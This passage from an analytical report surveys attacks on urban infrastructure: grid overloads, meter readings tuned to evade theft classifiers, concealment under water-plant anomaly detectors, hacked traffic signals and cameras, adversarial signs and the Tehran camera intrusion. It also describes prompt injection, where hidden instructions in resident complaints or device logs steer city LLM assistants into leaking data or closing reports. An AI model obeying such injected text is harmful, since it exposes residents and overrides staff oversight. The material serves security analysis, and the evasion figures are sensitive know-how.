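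Detailed data on London's local grid is not public, so the researchers built a model with power lines running along the roads from nine real substations. Each line could carry 10% more than its usual peak. Above that, it switched off, along with every line downstream. On a street of 100 homes with a normal peak of 200 kW, the limit would be 220 kW. A home charger draws about 7 kW, so three extra cars charging at peak time would exceed the limit and cut the street's power.

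With electric-car adoption at 15%, compliance of 9.4% cut off 5.6% of residents, and compliance of 26.8% blacked out the whole city. The result depends heavily on the lines' spare capacity, as it did when 17% of people complied and car adoption was 20%:

| Spare capacity on each line | Residents without power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

The 10% figure is for a heavily loaded grid, and the main simulation applies it to every line at once. Real cables take time to heat up and can often carry a small overload for a while, so the simulation probably exaggerates the blackout by switching them off immediately. The attacker would also have to reach about 2.7 million Londoners before anyone warned the public. Raman and colleagues point out that an attacker who could reach enough people directly could send the message minutes before the peak, without waiting for people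 to forward it.

### Meter readings that hide theft

Some electricity thieves tamper with their meters so that they report less than the household uses. Utilities can look for them with a classifier, a model that labels each day's readings as normal or theft. The thief controls the readings and wants the lowest total that passes as normal:

$$\min_a \sum_i a_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(a)=\text{normal},\; a_i\ge 0,$$

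where *aᵢ* is the reading for one half-hour and *f* is the classifier. Unlike someone altering a photograph, the thief doesn't need to stay close to an original, so the search can start near zero and raise the readings only as far as necessary.

*SearchFromFree* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2020) tested adversarial attacks on electricity theft detection using meter data from Ireland. Three types of neural network distinguished normal days from simulated thefts with 87% to 97.5% accuracy. A thief who multiplied every reading by the same fraction had to report over 20 kWh a day, out of an average of 32.05, to escape detection on more than 65% of days. Readings optimised to evade detection were extremely low, by the researchers' account, yet the best classifier caught only about 20% of them when the thief did not know its parameters, and almost none when the thief did.

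At an assumed price of 30 cents per kWh, the bills would look like this. The 2 kWh in the last row illustrates an "extremely low" reading and was not measured.

| Reported use | Daily bill | Utility's loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 32.05 kWh | $9.62 | – |
| Every reading cut to 65%, 20.8 kWh | $6.25 | $1,230 |
| Optimised, 2 kWh | $0.60 | $3,290 |

Other customers may eventually pay for the loss through higher prices. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that thieves of all kinds take up to $6 billion of electricity a year in the United States.

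Escaping detection for a day is much easier than for a month. If the best classifier catches the optimised readings 20% of the time, it should flag the thief on about 6 days out of 30. It wrongly flags normal records 2.6% of the time, or less than one day a month for an average honest customer. A utility that counted flags over a month could separate many thieves from honest customers, but it would miss a thief who knew the parameters and might accuse a family that had gone on holiday.

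The thefts in these tests were generated with six formulas, and both the utility's and the thief's models were trained on this generated data. Real thieves may behave differently, and a real thief's model might resemble the utility's less. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2020), a longer version of the study, assumes that a utility would keep its classifier on an isolated server, so a fully informed thief would mainly be an insider. Neither version tested a classifier that a utility was using.

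Utilities can also detect theft by comparing meters. If 50 homes use 32 kWh each, a meter at the local transformer should record about 1,600 kWh plus line losses. If one thief's meter reports only 2 kWh, the home readings fall short by 30 kWh, or 1.9%, which could pass for ordinary losses, but ten such thieves would leave a gap of 300 kWh. *EnThM* (2026) proposes a hierarchy of these checks and describes an alternative with double metering as too expensive to be practical.

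### Water readings that have to agree

Water utilities use anomaly detectors to warn staff when readings from tanks, pumps and pipes are inconsistent with each other. An attacker who wants to overflow a tank could open a valve and falsify the level reading to hide the rise. The utility could lose water and equipment, and residents could lose their supply. If the tank held treatment chemicals, the overflow could also injure workers.

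Falsifying the level is often not enough, because flow into and out of a tank determines how its level changes. Suppose 100 cubic metres an hour flow into a tank and 80 flow out. If its floor area is 50 square metres, the water rises 40 cm an hour, or 10 cm every 15 minutes. A detector can predict each reading from the previous one and the flows, and then calculate

$$z=\left(\frac{\text{reported level}-\text{predicted level}}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

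where *σ* is the usual error, say 2 cm. If it raises an alarm when *z* exceeds 9, it tolerates differences of up to 6 cm. An attacker who reports a constant level is 10 cm off after 15 minutes, which gives a *z* of 25 and triggers the alarm.

If the attacker reports a rise of 4.5 cm, the difference is 5.5 cm and *z* is about 7.6, so the alarm does not go off. After two hours the water has risen 80 cm but the reported rise is only 36 cm, so the attacker has hidden 44 cm. Whether the tank overflows depends on how much room it had at the start. A detector that added up the differences over time would catch this attack, because the errors of an uncompromised sensor would mostly cancel out.

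The attacker could instead falsify the flow readings to match the false level, as in Wang and colleagues' example of an acid tank. But water that leaves one tank enters a pipe or another tank, where other sensors measure it, so each false reading may require another, possibly on a device that the attacker doesn't control. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) examines attackers who face limits when they conceal an attack. The paper's references include WADI, a small water network built for research. Because such a network has no ordinary customers, its normal readings probably vary less than a city's, and attacks may be easier to detect there.

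*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) combines the limits that a plant's detector and physics place on an attacker to check whether the attacker could damage the plant before the alarm goes off. It reports that detectors that learn only from data, without a physical model, can still miss some attacks because they do not accurately capture how the plant works. Detection does not protect a plant if an intruder can act faster than staff can respond, and an attacker who controls the pumps directly may not care whether an alarm sounds afterwards. Shi and colleagues cite a recent warning from US agencies that state-sponsored attackers were exploiting industrial controllers at energy and water facilities.

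### Assistants that read what residents write

City assistants based on language models answer residents' questions or summarise complaints and applications for staff. An attacker controls only the text these assistants read. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for government chatbots, compares prompt injection with an older kind of attack on databases. A well-built database treats whatever a resident types into the name field strictly as a name, but a language model has no equally reliable way to avoid treating the text of a complaint as instructions.

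*CivicShield* describes a test in which HiddenLayer, a security company, used a single prompt to bypass the safety rules of all the major models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Newer versions have since replaced many of those models, and getting a general chatbot to break its rules does not show that an attacker could steal a resident's data from a city.

The possible harm depends on what the assistant can access. A chatbot that can read only public web pages has no private records to leak, and if a resident tricks it into giving a silly answer, that mostly affects the resident. An assistant that reads everybody's complaints and searches case files is more dangerous. Hidden instructions in one complaint might make it copy another resident's address into a reply, or mark a report of a gas leak as resolved.

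Text is also cheap to resend. If an injection works once in 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95.$$

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is still a concern when it targets an online form that accepts unlimited submissions, because the attacker can keep trying. The same rate might be reassuring for an attack that relies on a patterned shirt.

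Assistants also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) cites a Futurism article reporting that New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, shut down the city's chatbot in 2026. Journalists had earlier found that the chatbot gave business owners unlawful advice in reply to ordinary questions. Tests of prompt injection therefore need a comparison without an attack, as tests of patterned clothing do. Tests for leaks need one too, because a badly configured assistant could give private data to someone who asked innocently.

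Shi and colleagues had Claude Code, a software agent made by Anthropic, search equipment logs from a simulated power grid for signs of attack. Given some examples, it found 77.78% of the attacks, but the test may have included as few as nine, since 7 out of 9 gives the same percentage. Their design requires a person to check the agent's findings before anyone acts on them. However, an attacker who has taken over a device may be able to write hostile text to its log, which the agent would then read.

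## Tests and inspections of equipment in use on streets

In most experiments on utilities, the attacker has already taken over a meter, a weather feed or a controller. Researchers can examine installed equipment to find out how hard such a takeover is.

### Traffic signals in Michigan and Georgia

In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Ghena, Beyer and colleagues report what they call the first public security evaluation of a traffic signal system in use. A Michigan road agency gave them access to its network of just under 100 signals, which it had linked by radio because they were far apart. The team found that the radios did not encrypt their messages, devices across the network still had their factory passwords, and the signal controllers ran outdated software with a known flaw.

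Anyone who got into the network at one point could send commands to every junction. In the field test, the researchers connected to a radio more than half a mile away and used it to reach a controller at a different junction. They demonstrated their attacks on the lights at one T-junction. The network had nearly 100 signals, and MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan's Traffic Lights* (2014) gives that figure as the number of lights they hacked. The attacks were system intrusions and involved no AI.

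Even with full control of the controller, the researchers could not give conflicting streams of traffic a green light together, because each cabinet contains a hardware device called a conflict monitor. Its circuit board has a wire, fitted by engineers, for each pair of directions that may go together, such as north and south. If the controller commands a pair that has no wire, such as north and east, or makes a yellow or red light too short, the lamps start flashing. An intruder on the network cannot change the permitted pairs, because they aren't stored in software. Someone who opened the cabinet could remove the monitor, but only in view of the road.

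The monitor still allows any combination of lights that is safe, even if it doesn't help traffic. An intruder could hold all the lights at red, shorten the greens or clear a path for their own car. They could also trigger the monitor on purpose, which would leave the lights flashing until a technician reset them at the cabinet. If an intruder did this at 100 junctions, five repair crews, each taking half an hour per junction, would need ten hours to reset them all.

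Small changes to the timing would cause less disruption but could go unnoticed for much longer. Ghena and colleagues cite a Boston study in which better timing at 60 junctions was worth $1.2 million a year, or about $55 per junction per day. Undoing such an improvement would cost roughly as much, though an attacker who sought the worst timing could probably do more damage.

The team expected to find similar weaknesses elsewhere, partly because another researcher had found them in a different manufacturer's traffic sensors. MIT Technology Review reported that more than 40 states used such systems. That same month, the US Federal Highway Administration told road agencies about the research in its *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014). The controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security". The inspection covered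 one agency twelve years ago, so it cannot show how many signals have these weaknesses today.

Highway agencies now have more equipment to protect. *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026) describes a project that Georgia Tech and the Georgia Department of Transportation began in December 2025. The department is testing AI that searches its statewide camera network for crashes, stalled vehicles and wrong-way drivers. It also operates remotely controlled gates on lanes that change direction during the day. Letting cars into these lanes at both ends would be the equivalent of showing conflicting green lights.

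The researchers are using a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, to study the industrial controllers that move such gates. They are also testing machine learning that flags unusual data. The work is preventive, and gHale reports no flaws so far.

### False jams on live map services

Testing a navigation service requires less cooperation, because anyone with a phone can send it data. In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart through Berlin with 99 second-hand phones in it, all running Google Maps. The map showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. Google responded that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but could not yet recognise a handcart.

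Weckert's video shows that the map changed, but it doesn't show how many drivers took another route. An empty street was also the easiest place to change the map, because few real cars were there to send data that conflicted with the data from the phones.

Attackers can simulate phones with software instead of using a cart full of real ones. In 2014, students at the Technion in Israel used simulated phones to create a false traffic jam on Waze, another navigation app owned by Google. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016) describes how researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, faked traffic on Waze and also followed a real user. They could follow the user by placing simulated phones nearby because the app showed drivers to each other.

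Waze later stopped the app from sharing a user's location while it ran in the background. This made people harder to follow but did not prevent attackers from simulating phones with software. The Santa Barbara team proposed that phones use short-range radio to confirm that they had been near each other, which simulated phones cannot do. Both companies' services have changed a great deal since, so neither demonstration shows how many fake vehicles an attacker would need now.

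### Published sign attacks on commercial cars

Cars' sign readers, though not city equipment, are among the few commercial vision systems on which researchers have compared several published attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from brands popular in the United States, using stickers designed to hide STOP signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars.

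The team did not have access to the cars' software, so it designed the stickers by applying three published methods to two freely available detectors, which gave six designs for each type of sign. One car read only STOP signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, making 30 combinations of car, sign and design. The team tested each three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car read the sign every time. In the other two, the designs hid the STOP sign from the same car in all three runs, but no design hid the speed limit sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors their stickers weren't designed for. The published rates were also a poor guide to which method would work on a car. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed in every test, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the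 two successful designs.

Three runs per combination are too few to establish that an attack always works. An attack with a true success rate of 37% would succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time. The failures are stronger evidence, since all 84 runs of the other 28 combinations failed.

Wang and colleagues think the failures are partly due to the cars' memory. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work every time the car might detect the sign. A sticker that works 90% of the time would hide the sign through ten independent chances of detection only about 35% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign, because the car needs to accept it only once. A fake that fools the detector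 10% of the time would succeed at least once in ten such chances about 65% of the time.

When the researchers recalculated earlier results on this basis, the reported success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

However, memory cannot fully explain the results, because the car that the stickers fooled had a memory for signs, and no sticker fooled the only car without one. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered too.

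The team drove at 5 mph for safety, which may have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a normal road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at that speed but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, which gives its detector much less time to spot the sign. The researchers also judged success by what the dashboard displayed, although a driver who saw the STOP sign could still brake.

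Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate seems high, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, one of which they didn't test, and assumes that each brand's other models would behave like the one they drove.

### Pulsed light against cameras

An attacker can also spoil a picture before any AI model receives it. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures taken in quick succession into each frame. Short exposures capture detail in bright areas, and long ones in dark areas. This works as long as the light stays steady. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed a pulsing lamp at cameras so that some exposures received far more extra light than others. The mismatch caused some cameras to produce a darker picture, even though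 the lamp had added light.

The attack requires no access to the camera or knowledge of its software, but the results varied greatly between devices. The team tested eight, including a phone, two home security cameras and a driver-assistance unit, but no municipal traffic cameras. In the indoor tests, half of the phone's frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady lamp of matching brightness, as were about a third of the frames from one security camera. Four other cameras produced no frames that were even 50% darker. A seventh camera, which was not using HDR, produced frames at least 50% darker 27% of the time, so pulsed light can also affect cameras by means other than HDR.

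Comparing the attack with a steady lamp makes the damage look larger than it would to somebody watching the security camera at night. In one comparison, the median brightness of the camera's picture was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with the steady lamp and 9.0 with the pulsing one. The attack therefore made the ordinary night-time picture only about 20% darker. A frame 80% darker than the picture with the steady lamp would have a brightness of 13.6, which is still brighter than the ordinary picture.

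In all ten trials, the pulses did make this camera switch on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, which it normally does when it is too dark to see. It did not do so in any of the ten trials with the steady lamp or the ten with random flashes.

Distance and daylight are bigger obstacles on a street. In the indoor tests, the lamp was 2 metres from the cameras. Light weakens with the square of the distance, so at 10 metres a camera would receive 1/25 as much. In simulations with the lamp 4 metres away, the most powerful lamp darkened the picture by 80% at night but changed it by 3.5% during the day. The effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres.

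Outdoors, the team tested the driver-assistance unit in a parked car, with the lamp 3 metres away. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone became much darker, and the screen stopped showing the car's planned path or a warning that the path was blocked. An attacker has time to aim at a parked car, so this result is weak evidence of how the attack would work on a moving one.

A camera could protect itself by discarding any exposure that doesn't fit with the others. When Domeke and colleagues tried this on night-time images in their own software, it caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and reduced the typical brightness error from about 60% to 13%. They did not test it inside a commercial camera or against an attacker who knew about the check.

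### Licence plate readers open to strangers

Attackers can watch video from some licence plate readers without having to fool the AI. These cameras photograph passing cars and convert their plates into text. Matt Brown, a security researcher, bought a used police model made by Motorola and found that anyone on the same network could watch its video without logging in. The readers are supposed to be on private networks, but Brown found many streaming to the open internet.

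404 Media's *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool* puts the number of insecure license plate cameras found at roughly 170, and Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* puts it at more than 150. Both numbers are small, but each camera could record every car on a busy road.

AI makes this kind of exposure worse because the cameras themselves analyse the pictures. The streams contained each car's plate number, make and model along with the video, so an intruder didn't need a recognition model. Will Freeman, who runs a public map of plate readers, wrote a program that saved these details in a spreadsheet with the time each car passed. He said somebody with access to ten well-placed cameras in a city could follow people's regular movements. His program was a demonstration, and neither article reports anyone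 using these streams to track a driver.

Motorola told 404 Media that it had stopped selling the model in June 2022, that some customers had changed their network settings, and that it was helping them correct them. This would remove the cameras from the open internet, but Brown points out that anyone who got into the private network could still see the data. Researchers had found hundreds of openly streaming plate readers as early as 2015, and the problem persisted after that finding was publicized.

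The public test of hiding a plate from a licence plate reader, which used a camouflaged Toyota, has no published success rate. In October 2025, Florida made it a misdemeanour to coat or cover a plate so that a camera cannot record it.

### Counts of exposed cameras

Counts of exposed cameras differ by a factor of more than 100, mainly because they measure different things. *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek, cites security engineer Paul Marrapese's figure of nearly three million unprotected feeds, from a 2026 scan. *Nearly 22,000 Live Cameras With No Login Required* (Zukas, 2026), from a company that sells privacy software, reports far fewer open feeds, although the company found a similar number of cameras connected to the internet. The *TRACE Report* from Bitsight, a security company, describes a 2025 scan.

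| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Zukas | Cameras and recorders reachable from the internet | More than 3 million |
| SecurityWeek | "Unprotected" feeds | Nearly 3 million |
| Bitsight | Cameras streaming openly | Over 40,000 |
| Zukas | Cameras showing a picture without a login | 21,786 |

Only about 0.7% of the reachable cameras in Zukas's count showed their video to anyone who connected. SecurityWeek does not define "unprotected". Marrapese's earlier research concerned cameras with flaws that let an intruder bypass the password, so the larger count may include cameras that require one.

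The count of 21,786 is a minimum, because the company did not try any passwords or include cameras with other weaknesses. Cameras made by Dahua, one of the two largest brands, almost never appeared among the open feeds. Yet according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign*, attackers broke into thousands of them in June and July 2026, partly by guessing passwords. These cameras were actually attacked, whereas the other counts cover cameras that somebody could watch or attack.

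These numbers don't show how many city cameras are at risk. Most of the open feeds that Zukas describes were on home and mobile internet connections, although 404 Media's *40,000 Cameras, From Bird Feeders to Baby Monitors, Exposed to the Internet* reports that the 2025 scan also found cameras on public transport. City cameras are more often on private networks, where an internet scan can't find them. Attackers can still break into them, as they did with Tehran's traffic cameras.

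Cheap equipment accounts for much of the exposure. One class of budget recorder was open 27.1% of the time, compared with 0.06% for cameras from the largest brand, which now requires buyers to set a password before use. California banned default passwords on new devices in 2020 and the United Kingdom did so in 2024, but neither law applies to cameras already installed.

### Slovakia's speed cameras

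A strong password does little to protect a camera that arrives with a backdoor its owner doesn't know about. In August 2026, Slovakia's National Security Authority, the NBÚ, warned about several models of speed camera. Tom's Hardware's *Slovakia discovers Russian backdoors in 279 new traffic cameras* says that the country had installed nearly 300 of them, but the Slovak sources describe a much smaller deployment.

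According to The Insider's *Cyprus-sourced road cameras for Slovakia were manufactured in Russia* (2026), the interior ministry had planned to buy 279 cameras. It owned two, which were on trial. Their supplier, Soitron (2026), said that it had dismantled both, refunded the ministry and would not install the others it had bought. In *Varovanie pred významnou kybernetickou hrozbou*, NBÚ says that it analysed only a borrowed sample of one model, the NERO R-ONE, although the warning also covers two related product lines.

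The NBÚ found risks involving the true origin of the camera's hardware and software, and communication equipment that did not match the documentation. The Slovak television channel Markíza said it had obtained the full report. According to Politis' *Russian Technology Linked to 'Cypriot' Traffic Cameras in Slovakia*, Markíza reported that the device contained an undocumented mobile-network module and 12 preset Russian phone numbers, and that it could receive commands by text message. Anyone with access to the camera's network could reportedly watch its video without a password.

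These features do not prove that anyone intended to spy, because a manufacturer might include remote access for maintenance. They would still be dangerous, because whoever controlled the phone numbers might be able to command a police camera without the police knowing. A camera with its own mobile connection could also bypass the protections on the ministry's network.

This was a weakness, and there is no public evidence of an attack. Novinky's *V kamerách pro slovenské silnice byly ruské komponenty, přiznal ministr* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that there was no risk of a leak because the cameras were not yet in live operation. This argument is not entirely convincing, since a camera on trial beside a road can still film passing cars. Confirming that nobody had used the hidden access would require records of the cameras' communications, including any sent over the undocumented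 mobile connection.

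## Recorded attacks on city cameras, street equipment and services

Two suspect speed cameras in Slovakia were taken down before there was any public evidence that someone had misused them. A foreign intelligence service reportedly had access to Tehran's traffic cameras for years and used them to help plan a killing.

### Tehran's traffic cameras

On 28 February 2026, a US-Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The account of the cameras in the Associated Press story in SecurityWeek comes from two anonymous sources, an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and a person briefed on it.

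The person briefed on the operation said that hackers had got into almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and sent the data to servers in Israel. Both sources said that the angle of at least one camera let Israel follow people's daily movements near the leadership compound, including where they parked. According to the person briefed, algorithms helped work out people's addresses, their routes to work and who protected them.

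These details make up a pattern of life. Berman, in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, summarises a Financial Times report that Israel built such models for top bodyguards. Guards are useful to watch because their routines can reveal where the person they protect is. Suppose a minister is in the office on half of all mornings, and a guard's car is outside on 90% of those mornings but only 20% of the others. Seeing the car raises the chance that the minister is inside from 50% to

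$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}\approx0.82.$$

A second guard with the same habits would raise it to about 95% if the two came and went independently. Guards often travel together, so the second car would usually add less. A different kind of source, such as an informant, adds more because its errors are unrelated to the cameras'.

The operation also used sources other than cameras. The CIA had human intelligence on Khamenei, according to Berman, and Hvylya's *Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras for years to track Khamenei's security detail* describes the cameras as one of hundreds of intelligence streams. Free Press Journal's *Israel Used Hacked Traffic Cameras, Mobile Networks To Track Khamenei* adds that Israel used hacked cameras and mobile phone networks on the morning of the strike, and that its analysts had searched billions of data points for Iran's decision-makers.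 Amit Assa, a former Israeli security official, told the Associated Press that cameras matter most for confirming a person's identity before a strike.

Nobody has publicly explained how the intruders got in. Exposed cameras can't account for it, because a 2026 scan found only about 2,000 unprotected cameras in all of Iran, while Tehran alone has tens of thousands. Matt Brown, the researcher who found the open licence plate readers, suspects that Tehran's cameras were on a private network. He told Scientific American that getting into such a network is the hard part, because the cameras inside often don't require passwords. An intelligence agency could buy the same camera models and look for flaws in them, or tamper with equipment before delivery. A disloyal employee could also give intruders access.

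This was a system intrusion and probably also an AI-assisted attack, but not an input attack. The intruder did not need to fool a vision model, since an intruder who wants to follow people benefits from cameras that work well.

The evidence that AI was involved is mostly indirect. Ten thousand cameras record 240,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. But an agency could have people watch only the few cameras near the compound, and ordinary software could count how often a known car appeared there. The OECD's *AI-Driven Surveillance Enables Assassination of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the mention of "complex algorithms and data analysis" as a sign of AI. The entry has an AI-generated summary and provides no separate evidence about the software.

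The evidence that Israel had access to some of the cameras is fairly strong, because people on both sides say so, but the claim that it had access to almost all of them comes from one person. It is even less certain how much the cameras contributed, and both sides may have reasons to emphasise them. Israeli officials may want to make Iran distrust its own equipment and to draw attention away from informants. Iranian politicians may find hacked cameras less embarrassing than a spy close to the leader.

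### Warnings before the strike

Iran had five years of warnings that its cameras were vulnerable. In 2021, an exile group leaked camera footage of abuses in Tehran's Evin prison. In 2022, another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city and published gigabytes of footage and internal data. During the 12-day war in June 2025, Israel used Tehran's cameras to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary. The bombing injured President Masoud Pezeshkian.

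That September, Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, told Iranian media that "all the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel." Israel was apparently still using the cameras five months later.

Sanctions make repairs harder. SecurityWeek reports that Iran often relies on Chinese-made electronics, old systems and pirated software, which may not receive security updates. Turning the cameras off would also have deprived the government of a tool it used against its own population. It had installed them in response to waves of protest, and it uses facial recognition on subway cameras to identify women who don't wear the mandatory headscarf.

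The people of Tehran therefore lost privacy first to their own government and then to a foreign one. Most of the drivers and pedestrians whose movements reached the servers in Israel presumably had no connection to the leadership. Scientific American reports that some cameras also send out a numerical description of each face, much as the open licence plate readers sent out plate numbers. There is no public evidence that Tehran's traffic cameras did this.

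### Cameras in Israel, Ukraine and the Gulf

Armed groups and governments have used hacked cameras in other recent conflicts. According to Israeli media, Hamas hacked surveillance cameras in southern Israel before its 7 October 2023 attack and used them to watch army patrols.

In January 2024, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said Russian intelligence had hacked two cameras on residential buildings in Kyiv. Residents used them to watch nearby streets and parking areas. The SBU said the hackers turned the cameras to show air defences and important infrastructure, then streamed the video on YouTube. In *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras*, Antoniuk (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the SBU has secured about 40,000 cameras since the full-scale invasion in 2022.

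Six people working eight-hour shifts could watch the two cameras in the Kyiv case around the clock, so AI was not necessary. The case also suggests that the number of hacked cameras is a poor measure of the harm, because two cameras with a view of air defences could be more useful to an attacker than thousands that show driveways.

Since the start of the 2026 war, the security company Check Point has recorded a sharp rise in Iranian attempts to hack cameras in Israel and in Gulf countries such as Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Its chief of staff, Gil Messing, said Iran could use the video to monitor targets and assess damage after a missile strike. Israel's National Cyber Directorate warned hundreds of camera owners and told the public to change passwords and update software.

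Nearly all these accounts come from one side of a war. An independent investigator would need the cameras' logs to confirm who had watched the feeds, and a government at war is unlikely to publish those logs. However, the accounts describe the same method in several countries, so the practice is probably real even if some individual claims are wrong.

### The takeover of 14,000 Dahua cameras

The security company Hunt.io describes the largest recent case in *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026). Between 17 June and 22 July, one operator broke into more than 14,000 cameras and related devices made by the Chinese company Dahua. Confirmed cases with a known location were concentrated in Ukraine and Russia, although the largest group of victims was on Mexican and Vietnamese internet connections.

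| How the operator got in | Devices |
|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 12,324 |
| Using known flaws that owners had not patched | 1,923 |
| Going through the manufacturer's cloud service | 283 |
| Total | 14,530 |

The total is the sum of the three rows, so it is correct only if no device appears in more than one row. If some do, the true number is lower, but still at least 12,324.

Most attempts to guess passwords failed. The operator tried a list of about 55,000 addresses three times, with success rates of 0%, 0.044% and 0.38%, and the best attempt gave access to about 210 devices. But each attempt, like sending text to a city chatbot, requires almost no resources.

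On 1,923 cameras, the operator left a hidden account that survives a password change and, on most versions of the camera's software, a factory reset. The operator could therefore still watch through a camera that its owner believed was secure. The operator's software also saved pictures from the cameras and used simple measures of brightness and edges to discard those that were both dark and featureless. Hunt.io describes no use of AI in breaking into the cameras or sorting the pictures.

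The evidence comes directly from a server that the operator accidentally left open to the internet. Hunt.io copied 2,616 files from it on 23 July. Without that mistake, the victims might never have learned of the campaign. The files show what the operator did but leave the motive unclear. The software could create access codes that work without the camera's password, which Hunt.io considers the strongest sign that the operator meant to give someone else access.

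Nobody has published how many of these devices belonged to cities. Many were probably in homes and shops, since the operator attacked consumer internet connections and the affected devices included door intercoms. Some could also have been city cameras. Antoniuk cites a 2024 investigation that found about 24,000 cameras made by the Chinese companies Dahua and Hikvision in Ukrainian municipal surveillance systems.

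Ukraine's computer emergency team warned in October that attackers were getting into Dahua cameras by similar means. It did not say how many cameras were affected, when, or by whom, and Antoniuk says it is unclear whether the cases are connected.

A Russian report from the same month is weaker. Akinina (2026), in *В Казани хакеры взломали более 14 500 камер наблюдения*, published by the state broadcaster's site Vesti, relies on a Telegram channel. According to the channel, obscene drawings appeared on screens connected to Dahua cameras in schools, homes and businesses in Tatarstan, and unknown people offered to unlock the systems for 6,000 roubles. The headline places all 14,500 hacked cameras in Kazan, but the article says the leaked passwords came from cameras across the country. The number probably comes from Hunt.io's worldwide total, which is very close to it. The vandalism may still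 have happened, but the article is poor evidence of its scale.

### Crosswalk buttons with cloned voices

In April 2025, crosswalk buttons in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City, in California's Silicon Valley, began playing jokes in imitations of the voices of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The buttons normally play recorded messages that tell blind pedestrians when to wait and when to cross, but people seeking public attention had tampered with them. Language Log's *Crosswalk protest art* (2025) notes that an imitation of Jeff Bezos was heard in Seattle a few days later, and that AI voice tools make such clips easy to produce.

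The California crosswalk signals were hacked because Caltrans, the state's transport department, had never changed the manufacturer's passwords, as Hernandez showed from public records in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*. In Menlo Park, only signals owned by Caltrans were affected. Older signals were not affected because an intruder would have had to open a control box to change their recordings, whereas newer ones accept wireless connections from a nearby phone.

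These were system intrusions in which AI helped produce the recordings. The buttons contained no AI model to fool, and the intruders did not need AI to get in. A human impressionist could have recorded the same jokes, but AI probably made the prank quicker to prepare and more convincing, which helped it attract attention.

The attack mainly harmed people who could not see the lights. According to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold (2025), a disability-rights practice, the intruders replaced the safety message with the jokes. The office calls removing these safety features a civil rights violation. Caltrans then switched off the audio on the affected devices until it could fix them, so blind pedestrians were again left without the guidance.

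HSToday's *IoT Devices Make Municipal Infrastructure an Easy Target for Cyberattackers* reports at least 12 affected intersections and no injuries. An injury count would not include a blind person who waited through several green lights, took a longer route or crossed at the wrong moment without being hit.

*Denver's crosswalks hacked to broadcast anti-Trump messages* (Cluley, 2026) reports that two newly installed crosswalks played insults about President Trump in March 2026. The city said the devices were not supposed to be in operation yet, but someone had recently turned them on with their factory settings. GeekWire's *Seattle crosswalk hack more mischievous than malicious but not entirely harmless* had predicted that the crosswalk-hacking fad would fade as cities changed their passwords.

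The Denver message used a robotic voice, so there is no sign of voice cloning. It also kept the words "the walk signal is on", which gave pedestrians some guidance along with the insult. The two break-ins were similar, but the Californian one took more guidance away from blind pedestrians. A recording that told people to cross at the wrong time would be far more dangerous than either, but none of these accounts describes one.

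Basic password precautions could have prevented these pranks. The manufacturer could have required a new password before the device would work, the installers could have set one, and the agencies could have checked. In California, the manufacturer advised Caltrans and Menlo Park to use strong passwords, and Caltrans then found other intersections where it had to change passwords.

Such checks require a city to know what equipment it has. Public agencies in California and Nevada often cannot list all their connected devices, according to the HSToday article, whose author assesses their security. Some flaws also can't be fixed with a new password. The same article describes one that a Dutch researcher demonstrated in October 2024, which would let someone manipulate tens of thousands of traffic lights by radio. The Netherlands has to replace the affected lights, and the work will probably continue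 until at least 2030.

### Suisun City's emergency dispatch

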